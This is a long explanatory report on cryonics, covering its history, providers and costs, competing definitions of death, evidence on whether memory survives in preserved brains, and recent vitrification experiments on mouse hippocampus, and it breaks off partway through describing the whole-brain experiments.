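# Cryonics and revival: whether preserved brains could be restored, at what cost, and as whom

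## What cryonics proposes and what has to go right

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people after legal death, usually by cooling them to the temperature of liquid nitrogen (−196°C), in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Its advocates accept that nobody can revive them today. They are betting that most of the brain's structure survives for a while after legal death, that cold can preserve it for as long as necessary, and that some future technology can repair it. "Brain preservation" is a broader term that also covers chemical methods, with or without deep cooling. "Biostasis", common in recent writing, means much the same.

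The idea reached the public through Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, whose book *The Prospect of Immortality* circulated privately in 1962 and was published commercially in 1964. He argued mainly that freezing did not have to be harmless. If cold stopped decay, doctors in a later century could repair the freezing damage along with whatever had killed the patient. In June 1965 a small group, the Life Extension Society, offered to freeze the first volunteer for free. On 12 January 1967 James Bedford, a psychology professor, became the first person to enter cryonic storage after legal death, at his own expense rather than through the Society's offer. He remains in storage, now at the Alcor Life Extension Foundation in Arizona.

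As of December 2026, nobody has revived a human being, or any other whole mammal, from cryogenic storage. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* says more broadly that no complex organism has gone through the full procedure and come back. In Fortune (2024), Holger Reinsch, who heads a cryogenics centre at the refrigeration institute ILK Dresden, calls revival a remote prospect. Early embryos are the only form of human life that survives such storage. Cryonics Society's *FutureNews* (2026), an advocacy group's news page, relays a BBC report of a boy born to an Ohio couple from an embryo frozen for more than thirty years. But an embryo at that stage is a tiny cluster of cells, so protective chemicals soak in quickly and the cold reaches its centre almost at once. A human brain weighs well over a kilogram, and much of the difficulty of cryonics comes from that difference in size.

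### Who offers it, and at what price

Two nonprofits, Alcor (founded in 1972) and the Cryonics Institute (founded by Ettinger in Michigan in 1976), hold most of the preserved patients. (This report uses the organisations' word "patient" without implying that the person is alive.) Tomorrow.bio, a Berlin company, began in 2020 and keeps its patients with a foundation in Switzerland. Sparks Brain Preservation, a nonprofit in Salem, Oregon, preserves brains chemically and keeps them in a refrigerator. Southern Cryonics serves Australia, and Russia has its own storage.

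The counts below suggest that roughly 650 people are in storage, excluding Sparks, and that fewer than 5,000 living people have signed up with the three largest Western providers. The Cryonics Institute (2024) reported 2,255 members and 264 human patients that December. Its member count seems to include the patients, since the comparison site CryoComparisons lists 1,995 members and 268 patients three months later. The same site gives Alcor 1,442 members and 248 patients in February 2025, while an undated analysis, *A Mathematical Model of Alcor’s Economic Survival*, gives 252 patients. Tomorrow.bio claims more than 1,000 members and 20 patients, though the patient figure matches a count from March 2024 and may be out of date. The headline of RuNews24.ru's *109 россиян заморозили для будущего воскрешения. Есть шансы или они мертвы?* (2026) puts the number of Russians in storage at 109.

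Prices run from under $30,000 to over $200,000, but the gap is narrower than it looks because the Cryonics Institute's fee excludes standby, the team that waits near a dying patient so that work can start within minutes. *The Total Cost of Biostasis*, which compares five providers using figures from about September 2025, gives a total of $113,000 after adding a commercial standby plan and its completion fee to the institute's $35,000 fee for annual members. Alcor's price includes standby, according to CryoComparisons' *Alcor vs Cryonics Institute*. It also includes a large sum for upkeep. Alcor required $200,000 for a whole body in 2022, and its *Required Costs and Cryopreservation Funding Minimums* assigned $115,000 of that to the trust that looks after patients and $60,000 to the cryopreservation itself.

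Sparks has changed its prices most. In 2025 its founder, Jordan Sparks, paid for the procedure and storage, and a member in the central United States was charged about $13,000 for the team's travel, plus any days of standby. Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* now lists a flat $45,000 for a brain.

| Provider | Whole body | Head or brain only | Standby | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcor | $220,000 | $80,000 (head) | included | CryoComparisons |
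| Cryonics Institute | $28,000 to $45,000 | not offered | extra, $60,000 or more | CryoComparisons |
| Tomorrow.bio | €200,000 | €75,000 (brain) | included | *The Total Cost of Biostasis* |
| Sparks | $100,000 | $45,000 (brain) | rapid response included in the continental US | Sparks Brain Preservation |
| Southern Cryonics | AU$150,000 to AU$170,000 | none listed | extra, AU$60,000 to AU$80,000 | *The Total Cost of Biostasis* |

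Members also pay dues on top of the main fee. Alcor charges $15 a year for each year of the member's age at sign-up, so someone who joins at 30 pays $450 annually. Tomorrow.bio charged €50 a month or €9,999 for life in 2025, and its *Giveaway* valued the lifetime membership at €15,000 in November 2026. A life insurance policy that names the provider as beneficiary can cover the main fee. For a young and healthy Tomorrow.bio member, the premium for whole-body preservation can be as low as $30 a month. But that price is for term insurance, which lasts a fixed number of years, so a policy that ends at 60 won't cover the fee for someone who dies at 85.

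### What happens to the brain

Cryonics aims to preserve the brain's fine structure, where most neuroscientists think long-term memory is stored. A human brain contains roughly 86 billion neurons, or nerve cells. A neuron has a cell body, branching fibres (dendrites) that receive signals, and a long fibre (the axon) that sends them on.

A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. The first neuron releases chemicals into a narrow gap, and proteins on the second respond to them. In *Will Cryonics Work?*, the computer scientist and cryonics advocate Ralph Merkle puts a typical synapse at about one cubic micron, the volume of 176 billion carbon atoms in diamond. This supports his case because something so much larger than a molecule can suffer a lot of molecular damage and still be recognisable.

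Preservation starts only after a health professional has pronounced legal death following cardiac arrest. This is the rule in every jurisdiction known to McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (2024), who wrote *Biostasis*, a research roadmap for the field. A cryonics team then cools the patient, gives drugs to limit clotting and other injury, and may restart some circulation with chest compressions or a pump. In Britain, volunteers do some of this work. *The Brits Paying To Be Frozen After Death* (Rowlands, 2026) summarises a report on about a dozen people who practised preparing a body at a Sheffield hotel.

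The next step is perfusion, which means pumping a solution through the patient's own blood vessels. No other route reaches all of an organ as large as the brain in a reasonable time, because diffusion from the surface is very slow. If clots or swelling have blocked the vessels, the tissue beyond the blockage is left unprotected.

The solution may contain a cryoprotectant, a chemical such as ethylene glycol that replaces some of the water in the tissue and hinders ice formation. Growing ice crystals draw water out of cells and crush or tear surrounding structures. However, cryoprotectants are toxic at the concentrations a brain requires.

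With enough cryoprotectant and fast enough cooling, the tissue vitrifies. It thickens until it is solid, but its molecules stay disordered like those in a liquid, as they do in window glass, so no ice crystals form. Warming must also be fast, because ice can still form as the temperature rises.

Fixation is the other approach. Aldehydes such as formaldehyde and glutaraldehyde, which pathologists use to preserve tissue samples, bind the tissue's proteins together. The structure then holds its shape very well, even above freezing, but biological activity ends and no current technique can restore it. A provider can also fix the brain, then add cryoprotectant and cool it, a procedure called aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation.

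### Four meanings of death

Whether it makes sense to preserve a dead person depends on what "dead" means. Tomorrow.bio's *The biostasis concept of death* treats clinical, legal, biological and information-theoretic death as different events. To follow the argument, it helps to distinguish legal, cardiac, brain and information-theoretic death.

Someone is legally dead once an authorised person declares it. If a physician pronounces a woman with terminal cancer dead in a hospice, and a cryonics team then uses a machine to circulate her blood, she is still legally dead. According to McKenzie and colleagues, the team would ideally keep her brain metabolising, under anaesthesia, in a condition from which present-day medicine could in principle revive it.

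Cardiac death is the stopping of the heart and circulation. A man who collapses at an airport may have no pulse for several minutes and still survive because a bystander used a defibrillator. A doctor in 1900 would have correctly called him dead, because the tools of the time could not have revived him.

Brain death is the irreversible loss of all function in the brain, including the brainstem, which drives breathing. A motorcyclist with a catastrophic head injury can be brain-dead while a ventilator fills his lungs and his heart beats on its own. In many countries he is legally dead, and surgeons may take his organs for transplant if he or his family agreed.

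Merkle's criterion is information-theoretic death, which occurs when the brain's structure is so disrupted that no technology, however advanced, could work out the memories and personality it held. His example is a person who has a heart attack and lies undiscovered for a week. By then much of the tissue has broken down, and even perfect repair tools might have no record left to work from.

The case for cryonics depends on this criterion because advocates concede the other three: every patient is legally dead, the heart has stopped, and the stored brain is inactive. They deny that the information has gone. Cryonics Archive's *FAQ*, an archived Alcor text, bases the rationale for cryonics on the claim that patients who have not met the information-theoretic definition keep enough structure for future technology to restore them. Revival is a repair problem, possibly a very hard one, if the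 information survives. Otherwise, storing the body is no more useful than burial, and it is expensive.

Nobody can measure information-theoretic death. Merkle writes that there is evidence that current procedures do not cause it and no evidence that they do. The lack of contrary evidence is weaker support than it seems, because a test would require knowing which structures carry a person's memories and how much loss those structures can tolerate. Information-theoretic death may also have no sharp boundary. Merkle grants that severe dementia can destroy memories beyond repair, and a patient could enter storage with some memories still recorded and others lost. McKenzie and colleagues also allow that identity may be lost by degrees.

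### Two standards of success

Since nobody can revive a patient, researchers need another way to judge how well a patient has been preserved. McKenzie and colleagues distinguish two goals, each with its own standard.

One standard for judging preservation is whether it can be reversed today. Researchers cool an organ or animal, store it, warm it, and check whether it still works. An advantage of this test is that it needs no theory of memory. If an animal woke up and still knew its way through a maze, researchers wouldn't need to know which molecules had mattered. Whole brains are far from passing this test, and McKenzie and colleagues think provably reversible preservation of humans is probably not coming soon.

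The other standard is intact structure. Researchers examine the preserved brain, usually under an electron microscope, to see whether the features thought to hold the person are still there. A brain can pass this test even if its preservation can't be reversed with present tools. Passing means less, though, because the conclusion depends on having picked the right features and on a revival technology that does not exist.

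News reports tend to conflate preserving a brain's structure with restoring its function. Fortune mentions a rabbit brain that scientists recovered in near-perfect condition and, in the next sentence, human brain tissue that regained normal function after thawing at Fudan University in China. "Near-perfect" describes only the rabbit brain's structure, because a brain that has gone through fixation can never work again. The Fudan experiment restored function in brain tissue, not in a whole brain.

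Providers are divided in the same way. Sparks Brain Preservation considers its chemical method superior in quality to traditional cryonics, a claim about structure. *The Total Cost of Biostasis* calls that view highly controversial in the field. People who expect revival to restart the original tissue have reason to avoid aldehydes, while those who expect a scan and a computer model may not mind them.

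### The links of the chain

For a patient to come back, six things have to go right, in this order.

1. Preservation begins in time. People who live alone may lie undiscovered for days, and Merkle notes that relatives, medical staff and coroners have deliberately thwarted patients' wishes.
2. Preservation is good enough. The solution has to reach the whole brain, and the combined damage from illness, delay, ice and toxic chemicals has to stop short of information-theoretic death.
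3. Storage holds for decades or centuries, which requires an organisation that outlives its founders and stays solvent and legal.
4. Someone develops a working method of revival. The main candidates are molecular nanotechnology, meaning proposed machines that could repair the original brain molecule by molecule, and whole brain emulation, a computer model built from a scan of the brain.
5. Someone is willing to use the method on this patient, and to pay for it.
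6. The survivor is the same person who went into storage, rather than a new person with a similar set of memories.

As long as storage holds, revival can be delayed until a method exists and a society wants to use it. But the timing and quality of preservation are largely settled in the hours around death, and no later invention can recover information that was already lost. Even for preservation under ideal conditions, the 334 US physicians surveyed for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026) gave a median probability of 25.5% that enough information would remain.

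## What must survive in the brain, and how to check that it has

The physicians who gave that 25.5% had to judge whether enough information would remain, which is hard without knowing what in the brain holds it. A stored brain has no electrical activity. If long-term memory depended on neurons firing continuously, as a computer's working memory depends on constant power, every preserved patient would already have lost it, however good the preservation. The evidence is mostly against this, and the most direct evidence comes from heart surgery and from a one-millimetre worm.

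### Memory after the brain goes quiet

To repair the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart, surgeons sometimes have to stop a patient's circulation completely. They cool the patient first, typically to around 20°C or below, because a cold brain needs much less oxygen. As the temperature falls, the patient's electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of many neurons' combined signals made through electrodes on the scalp, breaks up into bursts and then goes flat. Stecker, Cheung and colleagues (2001), in *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, tracked these changes in 109 patients. The EEG went flat at 17.8°C on average, but patients varied widely, and only 60% had a flat EEG by 18°C or after 30 minutes of cooling.

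Patients who undergo deep hypothermic circulatory arrest generally wake with their memories. Percy, Widman and colleagues, in *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, sent questionnaires to patients in mentally demanding jobs and to someone who knew each of them well, usually a spouse. Surgeons had stopped circulation for 17 to 54 minutes in the 29 patients who replied. On a five-point scale where 3 meant "not much change", these patients rated themselves 3.01 on average and their informants rated them 3.00. A comparison group, who had aortic surgery without the arrest, scored 3.09 and 3.03.

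Self-ratings are a crude measure, and 16 of the 45 people approached did not reply. *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function* compared cognitive scores from before and after surgery, with less favourable results. Of 29 patients who went through the arrest, 11 had some deficit afterwards, and some types of memory declined. But 13 of 33 patients whose surgery did not require the arrest also had a deficit, which suggests that the operation did the harm rather than the arrest. In a randomised trial of 74 patients having surgery on the arteries of the lungs, reported by HealthDay, keeping blood flowing to the brain gave no cognitive benefit over stopping it for up to 20 minutes at 20°C.

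Some neurons may still be active when an EEG trace is flat. McDevitt, Gul and colleagues (2022), in *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest*, found that studies often defined silence as activity below two microvolts for two or three minutes, so faint or deep signals could have been missed. Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, saw slow waves in three of the nine usable recordings made during the arrest. The evidence from surgery therefore supports the claim that memory survives the collapse of nearly all coordinated activity, which is most of what the case for cryonics requires here, but it doesn't quite show that memory survives total silence.

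Drug experiments also suggest that a memory begins as a process and settles into something more durable. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, cite work in which blocking the production of new proteins during or shortly after training disrupted a memory, but blocking it six or more days later had no effect on recall. The most recent memories are therefore the most vulnerable. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Structural brain preservation*, accept that short-term memory probably depends on fleeting cell states that current methods may well not preserve. A revived patient would probably not remember the last moments before the procedure.

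Still, chemistry continues slowly in a brain at 18°C, so a memory could in principle depend on molecules that the cells keep repairing. To rule that out, researchers would have to stop the chemistry almost entirely and then revive the animal, which nobody can yet do with a mammal.

### The worm experiment

Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco tested whether long-term memory survives vitrification and revival in the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* (*Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2015). They used newly hatched larvae, which can form a lasting attachment to a smell they meet at that age. To train the larvae, they kept them on a dish of food for eight hours and wiped benzaldehyde, an almond-scented chemical, on the inside of the lid once an hour. Untrained larvae got distilled water instead.

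A day later the researchers soaked some of the worms in cryoprotectant, plunged them into liquid nitrogen for 30 minutes and rewarmed them in a water bath at 37°C. Nearly all survived. They froze others slowly in glycerol and kept them at −80°C for two weeks, and only about 20% survived. There were ten groups of at least 100 worms each, including controls, some of which were exposed to the cryoprotectant but not cooled.

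The researchers tested the worms' memory five days after training, when the worms were adults. They placed 20 at a time along the middle of a square plate marked from −6 to +6, with benzaldehyde at the positive end, and recorded their positions every 15 minutes for an hour. They used the average position as a migration index. Even untrained worms like benzaldehyde a little, so the lowest group average, for untrained, unvitrified worms, was still positive at 1.34. The highest was 4.23, for trained, unvitrified worms. Trained worms scored about twice as high as untrained ones whether or not they had been vitrified. Vitrified and unvitrified trained worms differed by 0.72 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.305).

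A difference of 0.72 is about a quarter of the spread between the lowest and highest groups, so the data fit either complete retention or a modest loss. The memory was also tiny, since a single pair of neurons governs this kind of learning. Alcor paid for the work and housed the laboratory (Vita-More, 2015, *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Simple Animals*). Radomski and Vita-More state in *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026) that nobody has independently replicated the result, and that a finding from about 300 neurons does not bear directly on mammalian brains.

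Even so, the effect of training was large, and it outlasted a pause at −196°C.

 

In at least one animal, then, a learned preference can persist without ongoing chemical activity. The experiment cannot show what physically stored the preference. Vita-More and Barranco left open whether it was a change in the structure of synapses or a more fragile chemical state.

### Connections, or something smaller

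The leading view, shared by 70.5% of neuroscientists in the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, is that long-term memory lies mainly in which neurons connect to which and how strongly. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, is strong if a signal from the first neuron has a large effect on the second. Its strength depends partly on how many receptor proteins the second neuron has at the junction, and it leaves a visible trace in the size of the dendritic spine, the small knob on which many synapses sit.

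Much of the support comes from work on engrams, the physical traces of particular memories. In 2012 researchers tagged some neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for forming memories, and later made an animal recall a specific memory by activating those neurons with light. Other teams have since erased memories, created artificial ones and linked separate ones. These experiments identify cells that take part in a memory, but they are weaker evidence about what changed in those cells, because activating a neuron engages both its connections and its internal chemistry.

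Another argument is based on the speed of recall. A person can recall something in under a second, even though doing so involves brain regions centimetres apart. In *Structural brain preservation*, McKenzie and colleagues argue that only electrical signals running through the connectome, the brain's complete set of connections, could work so fast. That seems right about recall, but a memory could be stored in some slower molecular form and a person could still use the connectome to retrieve it.

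Several findings make that more than a logical possibility. *Reinstatement of long-term memory following erasure of its behavioral and synaptic expression* describes experiments on the sea slug *Aplysia*. After the researchers erased a long-term memory, they could bring it back with training too weak to create one in an untrained slug, so something had evidently persisted. In cultured neurons, the procedures that reversed the effect of learning also removed synaptic swellings, but they did not selectively remove the ones that learning had added. This is not the pattern one would expect if the memory had been stored in those new synapses.

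Other candidates are inside single cells. Nagoya University announced in 2015 that its researchers had identified a "single-cell memory" mechanism in *C. elegans*. Neurons can also change how readily they fire by altering the ion channels in their membranes, or attach chemical marks to their DNA that alter which genes are active. Some candidates are outside neurons. One is the fatty myelin that other cells wrap around axons, which affects signal speed, and another is the mesh of molecules surrounding the cells. These mechanisms could work together, and some could hold copies of the same information.

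Spines on mature hippocampal neurons disappear in the cold and come back in the same places on rewarming, according to work that Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite. People keep their memories through deep surgical cooling, so the visible spine cannot be the only record of where a connection belongs. The loss of spines in a chilled brain may therefore be harmless.

### The worm that nobody can predict

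Critics have a simpler objection to relying on connections, based on the worm *C. elegans*. It has 302 neurons and, as *Fear conditioning in invertebrates* notes, a mapped connectome, yet researchers have not been able to predict its behaviour from that map alone. Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist who studies the worm, argues against cryonics on these grounds. He reasons that if a full map of 302 neurons is not enough, the task looks hopeless with a damaged map of 86 billion.

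Nobody plans to preserve only a wiring diagram, which is the plan this objection counts strongly against. Researchers draw a wiring diagram after looking at tissue, and it leaves out most of what the tissue contains, such as which receptors sit at a synapse and which channels line a membrane. For this reason, McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues set the target as the "biomolecule-annotated connectome", meaning the map of connections together with the molecules that determine how each connection behaves, and a preserved brain might hold both.

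Research on fruit flies gives some idea of how much can be predicted from a brain's wiring. Carboncopies Foundation's *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024) presents a model by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues. They gave an artificial network the measured wiring of the fly's motion-sensing circuits, then adjusted the unknown properties of its cells and synapses until the network could detect motion. Its activity matched recordings from real flies. But the researchers already knew that the circuits detect motion, and that knowledge made up for much of what the wiring map lacked. Nobody could supply a similar target for the circuits that hold one person's memory of a particular place.

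The reply to Hendricks therefore supports the case for preservation better than the case for revival. Keeping the extra molecules answers the objection that the information is lost, but someone would still have to learn how to read them. Researchers could learn the general rules from living animals at any time, but the details peculiar to one patient exist only in that patient's brain.

### How much loss a brain can absorb

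No preservation method will save every synapse, so what must survive depends a good deal on how redundantly the brain stores information. The most striking evidence of redundancy is a 2019 experiment by Park and colleagues, summarised in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025). Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond best to lines at a particular angle. Park's team cut whole dendritic branches off such neurons, destroying thousands of synapses, and the preferred angles did not change significantly.

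A memory of a particular conversation may be easier to lose than a preference for an angle. The preference is a general property that many inputs to the same cell may share, whereas the memory may not have so many copies. The damage in the experiment was also confined to a few cells in an otherwise healthy brain, while delay or ice can damage all the cells in a region at once, including any that held the spare copies. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues say that such studies are at an early stage and that the results depend on the type of memory.

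A second kind of redundancy may let future analysts infer a lost structure from what remains. Brain proteins occur in groups whose levels rise and fall together, so analysts might estimate a missing protein from the others in its group. Proteins on a cell's surface could act as a barcode for matching fragments of torn membrane to their neurons. This is conjecture for now, but researchers can test it. In their roadmap, McKenzie and colleagues propose training machine-learning models on well-preserved tissue and then measuring how well the models reconstruct damaged samples.

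### What the available checks can show

Traceability is the check that most practitioners trust. Researchers cut small blocks of the brain into very thin slices, image them with an electron microscope, and see whether they can follow each fibre from image to image and match each synapse to the neurons it joins. The Brain Preservation Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes research in this field, made traceability a main criterion for the prize that aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation later won. A good result is direct evidence that local wiring has survived, but it doesn't show whether the molecules at each synapse have survived, or the connections between distant regions, which are hard to follow with present microscopes.

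A brain can also fail a traceability test when its connections are intact. Cryoprotectant draws water out of the brain, and the shrunken tissue is hard to interpret. Washing the cryoprotectant out first may add damage that the stored brain never had. Some structures also change within minutes of the heart stopping, while ordinary resuscitation can still bring a person back, so perfect laboratory tissue is not a fair standard.

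Viability tests measure whether rewarmed cells are still alive. A living cell pumps potassium in and sodium out, so the ratio of potassium to sodium inside it falls sharply if its pumps fail or its membrane leaks. Fixed brains always fail such tests. The tests are a good way to measure the toxicity of a cryoprotectant, but they are weak evidence about memory, since a neuron might survive after losing many of its connections.

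Electrical tests come closer to measuring function. Researchers have vitrified and rewarmed slices of hippocampus that could still undergo long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses after repeated stimulation. This shows that the mechanism for storing new information still works, but not that the old information is intact. Slices are also easier to preserve than a whole brain, where the blood–brain barrier restricts what passes from the vessels into the tissue. The fullest test would be to pump warm, oxygenated blood through a rewarmed brain and look for organised activity. The roadmap notes that a brain revived in this way would have the same ethical status as the whole animal or person.

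Molecular mapping can show some of what can't be seen under a microscope. Researchers use spatial proteomics to measure which proteins are present at each location in a piece of tissue, and related methods to do the same for the RNA copied from genes. These maps could show whether receptors and channels have stayed in place. But researchers can't tell which losses are serious until they know which molecules matter for memory.

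Most of these checks are also a problem for an actual patient, because they use up the tissue they examine and cover only a few spots. A CT scan can show where ice has formed throughout a stored brain without harming it, but it cannot show synapses.

### Reading a memory from a preserved brain

All of these checks rely on a theory of what memory is made of. The Brain Preservation Foundation (2019) called the evidence for the usual theory compelling but "nowhere near sufficient", and cited a 2014 paper by Johansson and colleagues as a possible exception. It wants researchers to decode a memory instead. For example, one team could train some mice to fear a high tone and others to fear a low one, then preserve their brains. A second team would have to work out which tone each mouse feared from images of its brain alone. If the second team did much better than chance, the information would have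 to be in the preserved structure, in a form that someone can read.

Nobody has decoded a memory of any complexity from a static map of synaptic connections. According to Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories*, a podcast recording of a 2025 panel, the group Aspirational Neuroscience was still offering $100,000 to anyone who could decode one non-trivial memory this way. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues give a password and the route through a maze as examples of memories that would count. The Transmitter's *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections* lists panellists from Google Research and the Allen Institute, so interest in the problem extends well beyond cryonics.

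The group also runs a prize for work that brings decoding closer. Carboncopies Foundation's *Nominations for the 2025 Memory Decoding Prize* (2025) announced a July discussion of candidate papers and awards at a neuroscience meeting that November. Two papers from the associated journal club show the state of the art. Carboncopies Foundation's *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025) covers a study by Marco Uytiepo and colleagues of the synapses involved in a mouse's memory. Carboncopies Foundation's *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025) covers one by Zhuokun Ding and colleagues, who related neurons' wiring to their function. In both cases the researchers first knew about the cells' activity and then examined the structure, whereas decoding must start with the structure and work out the activity.

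A failed attempt to read a memory from a preserved brain would be hard to interpret, since the memory might be present in a form that nobody yet knows how to read. A success would be much more informative, and researchers could then repeat the test on brains that had gone an hour without blood, or that contained some ice, to find out how much damage makes the memory unreadable.

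## Vitrifying a brain without chemical fixation

People who hope that a preserved brain will one day work again can avoid aldehydes by vitrifying it with cryoprotectant alone. A cryonics team loads the brain with cryoprotectant and cools it until it turns to glass, but leaves rewarming it and washing out the cryoprotectant to the future. Laboratory researchers have to do those steps too, because otherwise they couldn't tell what condition the tissue was in.

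Ordinary freezing preserves brain tissue poorly. *Cryopreservation of rat hippocampal slices by vitrification* describes severe damage in frozen and thawed slices, but generally good to excellent structure in vitrified ones. The potassium-to-sodium ratio in the vitrified slices was 91 to 108% of that in untreated slices, a sign that the cells were still alive. The difference between the methods matters for people already in storage, because some were frozen rather than vitrified. Carrie Radomski has compared cryonics to the recovery of the Herculaneum scrolls, charred papyri that researchers have begun to read with new imaging. Mike Darwin, in *Decompacting Identity*, replies that the analogy has crucial limitations that affect the prospects of frozen patients.

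### Four steps and six kinds of damage

The most detailed recent account of the procedure is *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (German, Akdaş and colleagues, 2026), from a group in Erlangen, Germany. The group had to balance six kinds of damage: poisoning by the cryoprotectant, shrinkage of the tissue as the cryoprotectant goes in, swelling as it comes out, ice, cracking, and injury from the cold itself. Most ways of reducing one of these make another worse. Their work on slices of mouse brain 0.35 millimetres thick illustrates these trade-offs.

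The team first loaded the tissue with their solution, V3, which contains 59 grams of dissolved chemicals in every 100 millilitres: dimethyl sulfoxide, ethylene glycol, formamide and a polymer. A cell exposed to this mixture all at once would lose water violently, so the team raised the concentration in steps, from 2% to 30% at 10°C and then to 45% and 59% at −10°C. Small steps are gentler on the cells, but they keep the tissue in a toxic liquid for longer. Cold slows the poisoning, so the team used the strongest solutions below zero. But long exposure to cold also harms cells, even without ice, for instance by making proteins unfold. This harm is called chilling injury.

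Then the tissue has to cool past its glass transition, the temperature at which the thick liquid inside it sets into a glass. For the solutions that organ researchers use, this is about −120°C to −130°C. Ice can form above that temperature but hardly at all below it, so cooling quickly reduces the risk of ice. But it also makes the outside of the tissue contract before the inside does, which can crack the brittle glass. Slices that the team plunged straight into liquid nitrogen cracked. The researchers avoided this by laying slices on a copper cylinder at −196°C, which cooled them from below at an estimated 130°C per second, and lowering them slowly into the nitrogen a minute later.

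Rewarming takes the tissue back through the same dangerous temperature range. Ice crystals too small to see can form during cooling and grow as the temperature rises, so a slice that looked clear after cooling can turn white during rewarming. The team dropped the slices into a cold V3 solution, which warmed them at an estimated 80°C per second.

Washing out the cryoprotectant carries the opposite risk from loading it. The cells are full of cryoprotectant, so they draw in water and swell when the liquid around them becomes weaker. German and colleagues added mannitol, a sugar alcohol, to keep some of the water out, but the slices still grew by about 8% in area before returning to normal.

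The trade-off between preventing ice and avoiding poisoning is clearest in the choice of peak concentration. The team watched slices under a microscope for ice and separately measured how much oxygen the tissue used after exposure to different concentrations of V3.

| Peak concentration of V3 | Ice in the slice | Oxygen use afterwards (untreated tissue = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | throughout, on cooling | not measured |
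| 57% | slight, on cooling | not measured |
| 59% | none with fast warming, some with slow warming | 78 |
| 65% | none, even with slow warming | 46 |

With 65% cryoprotectant, the researchers no longer needed to warm the slices quickly, but the tissue's metabolism fell to less than half of normal. At 59%, the slices kept most of their metabolism but had to be warmed quickly. The range between too much ice and too much toxicity is only a few percentage points wide, though slices at 57% recovered despite a little ice.

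Judged by oxygen use, the chemicals caused nearly all of the injury to the slices' metabolism, and vitrifying and rewarming them did no further measurable harm. Slices that only soaked in 59% V3 used 135 picomoles of oxygen per minute, and slices that the team also vitrified used 131, compared with 173 for untreated tissue.

### Why the brain shrinks

A thin slice of brain soaks up cryoprotectant from the liquid around it, but a whole brain has to receive it through the blood vessels, where the blood–brain barrier slows its entry. The cells that line the brain's capillaries are sealed tightly together, and most dissolved chemicals cross them much more slowly than water does. A vitrification solution is also far more concentrated than blood (around a hundred times, in the case of M22, the solution Alcor uses), so it pulls water out of the brain by osmosis long before much cryoprotectant has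 got in.

German and colleagues suspect that astrocytes are largely responsible. These support cells have extensions that wrap around the capillaries, where their membranes are packed with aquaporin-4, a protein that forms water channels. Neurons have no such channels, so they should lose water more slowly. If this is right, a drug that blocks aquaporins might reduce the shrinkage, an approach the group considers promising.

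McKenzie and colleagues advise introducing high concentrations of cryoprotectant gradually, the usual way to limit osmotic damage. German's group first tried this on whole mouse brains, which shrank to 44.5% of the normal mass of 469 milligrams, became concave, and gave no electrical response afterwards. Pumping in full-strength solution from the start shrank them less, to 55.7%. The team then alternated full-strength V3 with a cryoprotectant-free carrier solution, so that the brain could take back some water between doses.

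With enough of these cycles, the researchers could vitrify a brain at its normal size. But such a brain swelled badly when they washed out the cryoprotectant, because water entered faster than the cryoprotectant could leave. They settled for an intermediate state, with the brain at about 70% of its normal mass. Lifespan Research Institute calls this an imperfect solution, which seems fair because the mass still varied considerably between brains.

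Cryonics practitioners have tended to treat a shrunken brain as a good sign, because it means the solution reached the tissue. Shrinkage also helps prevent ice by leaving less water to freeze. German and colleagues warn against maximizing shrinkage, because mouse brains recovered after losing about 30% of their mass but not after losing more than 55%. However, they tested whether the tissue worked again, and a brain might fail that test with its connections still in place.

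### Mouse brain tissue that worked again

Before this work, nobody had fully restored electrical activity to adult mammalian brain tissue after cryogenic storage. Isamu Suda and colleagues reported some activity in cat brains they had kept frozen for years at −20°C, but molecules still move and react at that temperature. German's group kept its slices below the glass transition for up to a week.

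The main test measured long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of synapses. The researchers stimulated the nerve fibres leading into CA1, a region of the hippocampus, 100 times a second for one second, and repeated this ten seconds later. About an hour afterwards, they measured how strongly the neurons responded to a single pulse. The response was 158% of its original level in untreated slices and 138% in vitrified slices.

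The response rose by 38% in the vitrified slices, about a third less than the 58% rise in the other group. German and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), but a comparison of eight slices with seven could easily miss a real loss of that size. The result is good evidence that the mechanism survives, though it may be weakened.

Synapses in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, gave the opposite result. There the vitrified slices showed more potentiation than the controls, 148% against 125%, and the difference was significant. This may not be good news, since a synapse that strengthens more than usual is also behaving abnormally. Neurons in CA1 needed more current to fire, while those in the dentate gyrus fired normally. Spontaneous signals arrived at their usual rate in both regions, and the group saw nothing that looked like a seizure.

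The researchers then tried whole brains. They removed part of the skull from dead mice and pumped V3 in through the aorta, leaving the brain in place. They cooled each brain to −140°C, stored it for one to eight days and rewarmed it. They washed out the V3 with a slow flow of liquid containing dextran, a large sugar molecule that helps keep water inside the vessels. Then they took out the brain and sliced the hippocampus for testing.

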